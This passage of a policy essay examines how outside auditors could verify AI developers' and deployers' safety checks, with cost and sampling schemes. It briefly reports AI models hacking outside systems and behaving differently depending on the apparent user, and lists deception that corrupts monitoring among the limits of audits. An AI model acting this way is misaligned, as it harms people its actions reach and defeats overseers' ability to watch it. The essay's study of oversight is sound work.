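This structure is sensible on paper because it calls for evidence that the controls work, not only a statement that they exist. But the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no way of enforcing it. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

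The accord originally had no dates either. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
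| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to review compliance |

Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would check. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under the agreed dates, it will be clear by February whether the companies have appointed people, but not whether any control works.

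An internal team also depends on executives listening to it. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord calls for an independent auditor but does not define independence. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she argues that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to examine only a narrow part of the system, or might have helped design the controls it is checking. Schellman sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the supply-chain and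 Gujarat studies support her concern about conflicts of interest.

Less than two weeks before the signing, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had proposed a definition. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. It also calls for them to control what they publish and to disclose their methods and the access they had.

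The condition on pay would still let a company choose and pay its evaluator, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

One signatory, Anthropic, has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and METR will publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

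Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies have had a partnership since December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so readers of Accenture's evaluations would need to know how it keeps them separate from its partnership work. Another signatory could set a looser standard and still keep its promise under the accord.

### False claims and the Federal Trade Commission

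A deployer that advertises a check it doesn't run can break American law even if no AI rule applies. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

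The FTC's case against Zoom, the video-call company, is a close precedent. The FTC alleged that Zoom had told customers since at least 2016 that their calls were end-to-end encrypted, meaning that even Zoom couldn't listen, when it actually used weaker encryption. Under a settlement announced in 2020, Zoom had to improve its security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. A retailer that falsely claimed to filter every reply could face a similar order. For most deployers, an outside check would become compulsory only after someone had exposed a false claim.

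Zoom paid no fine because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. Instead, the FTC obtains an order, and the company then risks a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. In the formula *pF*, *F* is therefore close to zero for a first offence, apart from legal costs, lost customers and the price of the assessments. Customers may also sue, and state authorities can enforce their own consumer laws.

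Someone also has to notice the false claim. Zoom's customers included security experts who could examine its software, but a shopper usually cannot tell whether a chat was filtered.

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that people at other AI companies had received demands for testimony.

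Anthropic and OpenAI also run their own models for customers, so the inquiries could test what the companies have said about checks in everyday use. The same law covers the retailer, but the inquiries reported so far concern companies that make AI, not businesses that buy it. Duball noted that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

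### The case for trusting companies first

Governments have reasons to let companies choose their own safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in safeguards that don't work, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed.

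The report proposes that companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies would have the power to check those claims, and legislators would use what they learn to write better rules. One of the report's contributors now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives incident reports, so both have a stake in the approach.

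The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, gave some support to the worry about speed when he told reporters that an earlier House report on AI policy had become obsolete because the technology had moved on. The vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writes for the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation. He sees the accord as a path towards an industry standard and in many ways a positive step, but he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

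Trump made a different argument, that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. That is true for an inspector who only visits. But METR's team had access like an employee's about two weeks after the accord, so the obstacle seems to be the company's permission more than the model's complexity.

California's "trust but verify" approach to AI still involves little verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Until it does, it will mostly rely on what developers choose to tell it. GAO found a similar weakness in EPA's handling of pollution reports.

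Critics of the accord doubt that voluntary checks can work while companies are racing each other. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the American broadcaster NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of companies' unsafe decisions. Safety filters raise the same problem when they protect people other than the company running them.

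In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, supports outside evaluation but argues that evaluators alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She also wants standards for measurement, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what evaluators find. The trials in Gujarat are consistent with her argument, since plants responded much more to the threat of closure than to inspections.

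The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public, for example by giving them a certificate to cite after an accident. The tests are also weak. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is hard to build a test that measures what the assessor wants to know. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

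Much of the argument for deferring to companies because they know best is about frontier models. Judging whether a new model could help someone build a weapon takes rare expertise, and the developer may well know more than anyone else. But to check whether a deployer's filter ran, such as a retailer's, an ordinary auditor only needs a complete list of requests to count how many reached it. The argument is therefore much weaker for deployers, although the law mostly leaves them alone.

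### What reaches an ordinary deployer

Suppose the retailer's filter has been off for six months. The table shows whether each set of rules would lead to an outside check that might reveal this.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Would anyone check the retailer's filter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of listed uses, from December 2027 | No, because a shop's support agent isn't on the list |
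| EU rules for general-purpose models | Model developers | No |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Mostly developers with revenue above $500 million | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | No |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses that sell to Americans | Only if the FTC had a reason to investigate |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring tools | No, because the audit covers bias in those tools |

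Outside checking therefore mostly reaches a few large developers. However, Local Law 144 requires ordinary employers to commission an outside audit, although few have published one. From December 2027, the EU's rules will let authorities demand records from any company that uses AI for hiring or lending, however small. The large developers also run their own chat assistants and coding agents, so an auditor under the accord might examine checks that millions of people rely on.

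The accord does not cover Amazon or Microsoft, which did not sign it. Both companies rent out guardrails that many other deployers use as their safety checks.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to bring in outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht. That would strengthen checks on developers but add none on the retailer. Duball reports that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, which are closer to what ordinary deployers do, although some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws.

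For now, the outside check the retailer is most likely to face is one that a customer or business partner demands. Desai describes a new offering that combines a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants report on a company's security controls, with a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1. It includes technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. A retailer that passed could still turn its filter off between tests, but it would have to turn it back on before the next one.

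## How could outside verification of deployers' checks be designed?

To catch a deployer that switches its filter off between tests, a scheme would need a record of every request and an auditor whom the deployer did not choose. The scheme might cost a company the size of the retailer about £16,000 a year, or less if auditors examined only a random share of companies each year. Nobody has yet tried such a scheme on AI deployers. The evidence for it comes mostly from other industries, which are only partly comparable.

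### How far the comparison holds

Deployers are in one way easier to check than factories. If a plant samples its waste water once a month, nobody can later measure what it released on the other days. A deployer can cheaply record every request, and an auditor can examine the records months later. The hard part is making sure that no requests are missing from the records.

But a deployer can change its settings in seconds. It might relax a filter's threshold or send some users to a different model at certain times of day, and an earlier audit would no longer describe the system in use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this problem *configuration drift* in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most powerful models. The fall in injuries after inspections in California is therefore a poor guide to what visits would do for AI guardrails, because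 a guard bolted to a machine usually stays there after the inspector leaves.

There are also far more small deployers, and no regulator has a list of them. An AI regulator might want to exempt the smallest firms, as OSHA does for injury logs, but headcount is a worse measure of risk for AI deployers because two people can run an agent that talks to a million customers.

Finally, unsafe output is harder to measure than a pollutant. Two good laboratories should get nearly the same result from the same water sample, but two reviewers may disagree about whether a reply about someone's medication was unsafe. Coverage doesn't require this judgment, because it only measures whether the filter ran.

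Random samples are also a poor way to measure how much unsafe content a filter catches. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three unsafe ones. An auditor would have to send unsafe test messages instead. If the filter caught 150 of 200, the estimate would be 75 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6 points, but the result would depend heavily on which messages the auditor wrote.

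The earlier findings about incentives apply best. Auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when the plants no longer chose and paid them, and there is little reason to think software auditors would behave differently. Deployers will probably also ignore audits that have no consequences, as many plants ignored inspections. The sampling formula works for any complete list of requests. The rates of under-reporting do not carry over, because they came from particular forms and rules. For example, employers leave out 40 per cent of injuries, but that figure is not an estimate of the share of failures that deployers hide.

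### What deployers would have to record

An auditor can test only what a deployer claims or what the law requires. If the law required audits but no particular checks, a deployer could avoid failing an audit by claiming nothing. An audit scheme therefore needs a short list of basic checks that each kind of deployer must either have or publicly admit to lacking.

For each request, the deployer would record the time, the product route, the guardrail's version and settings, its verdict and what the application did next. For an action such as a refund, the deployer would also record whether a person or an automatic rule approved it. A separate log would show who changed the settings and when. The deployer would send a hash of these records to an outsider every hour.

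At 2 kilobytes each, records of a million requests would take up 2 gigabytes, so storage would cost very little. Most of the expense would be engineers' time, especially for a company with several older systems.

The bigger concern is privacy. People tell chat assistants about their debts and illnesses, and a store of those messages would attract thieves. But an auditor can measure coverage and check settings without reading any messages. To judge the quality of the replies, the auditor needs the text of only a small sample. The deployer could delete the text after a few months, mask names and addresses, and let the auditor read the sample only on a secure computer. Masking sometimes fails, so customers should know that an auditor may see their conversation.

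Trade secrets are less of an obstacle for deployers than for developers. The retailer's auditor would see its instructions and thresholds but would not need the inner workings of the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies negotiating mergers already share secrets through "clean teams", whose members can read confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An auditor could also publish the filter's coverage but withhold its threshold, since knowing the threshold might help people evade the filter. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

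### Who selects and pays the auditor

An outside body could assign auditors and collect their fees. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and match them with audits, paid for by companies that opt in. Tech Policy Press carries a similar proposal for AI companies to pay into a common fund. Both proposals are mainly about developers, but a fund would also suit deployers, because thousands of them could share the cost. However, if joining is optional, the deployers with the most to hide will stay out. A compulsory fee would bring them in, but honest firms would have to pay it too.

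Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on its findings may still worry about losing the next contract, so independent pay is not enough. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. That limit is hard to meet with frontier developers because there are only a few to audit. It would be easy to meet with deployers, since a firm with 100 equal clients gets 1 per cent of its fees from each. But if all 100 clients prefer a lenient auditor, the firm still has a reason to be lenient, so having an outside body assign auditors matters even in a large market.

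The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. It criticises schemes in which developers typically choose and pay their certifiers, including a pilot in Connecticut. Under the pilot, the state may approve up to five private verifiers, and a certificate from one of them would help a company defend itself in court.

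Insurance may suit deployers even better than developers. Fathom, which promotes independent verifiers, points out in *The Missing Layer* that customers harmed by an AI system sue the company whose name is on the product, not the company that made the model. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI.

An insurer has a reason to look only for failures that lead to claims. If a stranger is harmed because a filter was off but never learns this, they won't file a claim and the insurer won't have to pay. Checks that protect strangers therefore need an auditor assigned by a regulator.

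### Who checks the auditor

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of fabricating evidence for security audits. According to *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* (Shnider, 2026), the whistleblower alleged that hundreds of start-ups received SOC 2 reports built from templates, that the evidence included notes from board meetings that never happened, and that audit firms signed the reports without doing real checks. Shnider works for Coalfire, which itself sells assessments.

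Delve's founders deny the allegations. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quotes one as saying that the posts mix fabricated claims with data taken out of context. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

American accountants already inspect one another's audits through peer review. The Journal of Accountancy reports that their professional body, the AICPA, has given reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work. According to CertPro, a compliance firm, the guidance encourages reviewers to examine several audits from firms that do many, and to check whether the auditors adapted their tests to each client.

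This should catch identical reports, but a reviewer who reads only the auditor's files could miss an invented log that looks convincing. To catch one, a second auditor would have to repeat some audits from the original records and the suppliers' bills. If an audit costs about £10,000 and second auditors repeat one in ten, the repeats add about £1,000 to the average cost of an audit.

Someone also needs the power to remove bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials. It would resemble the American board that Congress created to oversee the auditors of listed companies after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that other professions took decades to build such institutions, usually after a crisis.

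California has begun to regulate outside verification of AI. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), one law signed in September sets criteria for organisations that verify AI, and another requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the second law covers, which assess controls that companies need to comply with state law. That law probably would not cover a voluntary audit of the retailer's filter. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

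Registration does not define an adequate audit. Khari Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for one.

### How auditors draw their samples

The auditor should sample each product route separately. If one route carries 1 per cent of the traffic, a random sample of 300 requests from the whole system will include about three from that route, which is too few to reveal much. Separate samples take more time, and the auditor first has to know which routes exist. Brundage and colleagues use the term *portfolio blindness* for when an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. The model provider can help by listing every account and access key that the deployer uses.

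Experts disagree about how useful random samples are. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors must observe a model when nothing signals that it is being watched. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be. A sample of past traffic avoids this problem. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

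Both are right, because they have different goals. A random sample is a good way to check whether the filter ran, but testing whether a new trick can get past it requires someone to invent the trick. The deployer's own staff may be best placed to do that because they know the system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that outside assessments add to developers' internal safety work but do not replace it.

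### Rewards for disclosure and penalties for false reports

Each month, a named manager would sign a statement of coverage for every route. A deployer that promptly reported a gap and fixed it would repay only what it had saved because of it, as under EPA's policy. As with that policy, deployers would mostly report lapses they could admit with little harm to themselves.

The penalty for a false statement must then be large enough to deter lying. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, if the retailer would pay £20,000 for admitting a gap and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught lying, the penalty for lying must be at least £100,000. If better audits raised that chance to 50 per cent, £40,000 would be enough. A regulator that cannot raise fines therefore has a strong reason to pay for better audits.

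Severe penalties can also frighten honest people. A manager who might lose their job over a counting error will want to say as little as possible. The rules could let a deployer correct its figures without penalty until an auditor asks for that month's records. They could also reserve the heaviest penalties for people who knew a statement was false.

### Should suppliers check their customers?

The company that hosts the model already knows how many calls each customer makes and may know how many went through its own filter. It could send these totals to an auditor every month at little cost, without anyone reading the messages.

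It is less clear that the host should decide whether its customers comply, because it earns money from them and would be reluctant to suspend a large one. The host might also favour customers who rent its own filter over those who run an equally good one on their own servers. A small shop that lost access because of a mistake might have nowhere to appeal.

It is better for hosts and developers to provide the counts and leave the judgement to an independent auditor. A developer could also require customers to keep a filter on as a condition of use, as Microsoft does for some of its settings. If a deployer has downloaded an open model and runs everything on its own servers, no supplier has a count, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as network records or payments for completed orders.

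### AI Assurance Levels

Audits vary widely in depth, and readers of a certificate often can't tell how much the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) and would require each audit report to state which level applies. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, and two work for a company that sells AI certification and insurance.

| Level | Length | What the auditor uses | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
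|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests through the model's interface, some internal documents, the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Wider technical access, samples of logs, staff interviews, repeats of the company's own tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
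| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, people and decisions; continuous monitoring | Collusion between several parties; deception that corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

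The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and they check that the system they tested is the one customers use. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment. An AAL-4 audit should stay reliable even if a determined, well-funded company tries to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it could one day help verify agreements between the United States and China.

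In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027, but only with heavy investment. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

These levels and prices are for frontier developers. Even the cheapest audit would cost many times the £30,000 the retailer spends on its filter. But the retailer has one agent and a few routes, so a similar audit would be much smaller. At AAL-1, an auditor would read the retailer's settings, send some test messages and accept its list of routes. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare the list with the model provider's records and interview the engineers. At AAL-3, an auditor paid by someone other than the retailer would receive the retailer's records continuously. At AAL-4, every reply might come with an attestation.

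For most customer-service agents, something like AAL-2 seems right. AAL-1 is too weak, because the retailer could leave the phone app off the list. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would cost too much for an agent that handles parcels, though an agent that moves large sums of money might justify them. The retailer could still adopt AAL-4's tamper-evident logs, which are cheap.

Brundage and colleagues also propose certificates that lapse when something important changes. The retailer's certificate would list its model, filter, threshold and routes, and would be suspended if the retailer lowered the threshold without a review. Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Amazon updates its filters automatically, and auditors could not keep up if each update cancelled the certificates of everyone who used them. A sensible rule might be to suspend a certificate when the deployer weakens a check, and to repeat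 an automatic test when a supplier updates a check.

### Certificates and insurance

The best-known certificate for AI agents is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors review a company's controls, and testers attack its agents in simulated conversations. LRQA, an assessment firm that works with AIUC, says the testing involves thousands of these simulations every quarter. BSI audits the operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists data leaks among the common risks of support agents that the standard addresses.

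Schellman, the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, says that more than 60 security executives helped develop the standard. In October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in a combined offer of AIUC-1 and SOC 2. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. arc42's *AIUC-1*, a page on a software-quality site, cautions that AIUC is a small commercial company.

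AIUC links the certificate to insurance. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice-software company ElevenLabs was the first to get this insurance, which covers what its agents do when customers deploy them. Its systems went through more than 5,000 simulations for the certification.

In an episode of a podcast listed as Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, AIUC and Schellman argue that insurance gives testers a stake in the result. This is an advantage over an auditor who loses nothing by being wrong. But the insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, so the strength of the incentive depends on how much of any loss AIUC would bear. AIUC also has a reason to certify more companies, which is an incentive to test less strictly.

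In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC's Kvist compared its work to independent crash tests for cars. The comparison is useful, but unlike a car's bumper, an AI filter may not stay in place after the test. If the retailer's agent passes 5,000 simulations, its customers have good evidence that the filter works when it is on, but they still don't know how many of last month's requests went through it.

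A certificate can also cover the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessment schemes could overlook the most important causes of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most. It cites New York's law on hiring tools, which it considers too narrow to have changed much about how employers behave. Similarly, an audit of the retailer's content filter could show 100 per cent coverage while the agent gave customers wrong information about their right to a refund. The certificate should state which checks the auditor examined, which it left out and how old the evidence is.

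The tests will go out of date because people keep finding new ways around filters. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies choose a lenient auditor. The law could require deployers to measure coverage and error rates, and leave the choice of test messages to a technical body that changes them often. AIUC already updates its standard every quarter. Coverage changes much less than the tests do, so auditors could start measuring it now.

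### A scheme for the retailer

For example, suppose the retailer receives a million requests a year through its website and phone app. Every month, an assigned auditor compares the model provider's count of requests with the filter's count. Over the year, the auditor also draws 300 requests from the website, 300 from the app and 300 refunds from the payment company's records. Each sample has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing a failure that affects 1 per cent of the list it is drawn from.

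The auditor draws a quarter of each sample every three months, so the retailer can delete message text after four months. The auditor also reads 300 of the conversations in full and sends 200 test messages from ordinary accounts. The costs below are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log storage and software | | £1,000 |
| Engineers' time to set up the records | £6,000, spread over three years | £2,000 |
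| Retailer's staff time during the audit | 5 days at £400 | £2,000 |
| Auditor | 13 days at £800 | £10,400 |
| Back-checks | A second auditor repeats one audit in ten | £1,040 |
| Total | | £16,440 |

This scheme would reveal an app without a filter in the first month, because the two counts would differ by about a tenth. The settings log would show a filter left in test mode. The auditor could still miss a route that used an undisclosed model account. If the audit found a gap, the retailer would have to fix it by a set deadline, and the auditor would check again. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports a similar argument, that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe.

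The scheme costs more than half as much as the filter, which is a serious objection to requiring it every year. Most companies also wouldn't pay that much voluntarily. In the earlier example, the honest software company stood to gain £10,000 a year from proving that its filter ran, so it would lose money on this audit if it had only one customer. If it ran the same system for ten retailers, one audit could serve all of them.

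Deterrence may also not require auditing every company every year. Suppose the regulator picks one company in five at random each year, the auditor almost always notices a missing filter, and the regulator fines half of the companies it catches. A company without the filter then has about a 10 per cent chance of being fined each year, above the retailer's 6 per cent threshold. The average cost falls to about £5,700, but customers of the other four companies have no new audit to rely on that year.

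### A lighter scheme for a small deployer

An online florist with five employees and 20,000 requests a year, whose agent runs on a rented platform, cannot spend £16,000 on an audit. Desai warns that if assurance costs too much for small firms, parts of the market will go unchecked.

The florist could rely on a yearly audit of the platform. The platform would record coverage for each customer and log any change to its settings. ElevenLabs says its safeguards may already meet up to 75 per cent of the AIUC-1 requirements for agents built on its platform. The florist would sign a one-page statement each year and list any other AI tools it used.

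| | Retailer | Florist |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Its own logs, with hourly hashes sent to an outsider | The platform's logs |
| Outside count | Model provider's and payment company's records | Model provider's bill to the platform, split by customer |
| Sample | 900 requests and refunds | 59 requests, if selected |
| Audit | Every year, or one company in five at random | One company in 20 at random |
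| Average cost per year | About £16,400, or £5,700 with random audits | About £120 |

The florist's £120 covers £40 towards random audits that take one day each, £30 towards a £30,000 platform audit shared by 1,000 customers, and £50 for its own time. Its filter costs about £600 a year, assuming the same cost per request as the retailer. If the largest fine is £20,000, running the filter makes financial sense when the chance of being fined for not running it is at least 3 per cent. Auditing one florist in 20 at random makes that chance about 5 per cent, provided the auditor finds the missing filter and the regulator always imposes the largest fine.

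A sample of 59 can miss a failure that affects 1 per cent of requests. For the florist, that would be only 200 conversations, but a missed failure of the same frequency at a small clinic could do much more harm. Eligibility for the lighter scheme should therefore depend on what the agent does as well as the size of the company, and a two-person firm that gives medical advice should be subject to the fuller scheme.

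Finding enough auditors would be difficult but possible. If an auditor works 200 days a year and each full audit takes 13 days, yearly audits of 10,000 companies like the retailer would need about 650 full-time auditors, not counting back-checks. Randomly auditing one in five each year would need about 130. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a match for every role on the development team, which would be hard at a frontier developer. But auditing the retailer mostly involves comparing records, which ordinary computer auditors can learn to do.

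Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers for the more technical work, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* promises to address barriers to the industry's growth. Auditors may also refuse risky clients for fear of lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors who follow good practice limited legal protection, as long as injured people still have somebody to sue.

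A government could start with the companies that make the boldest claims or run the riskiest agents, and treat the first years as an experiment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an assessment method needs evidence that people can use it and that it works. The regulator could randomly split the eligible companies into two halves, audit every company in one half each year and one in five in the other, then use the model providers' counts to compare coverage. If coverage were about the same in both groups, the cheaper one-in-five scheme would be enough.
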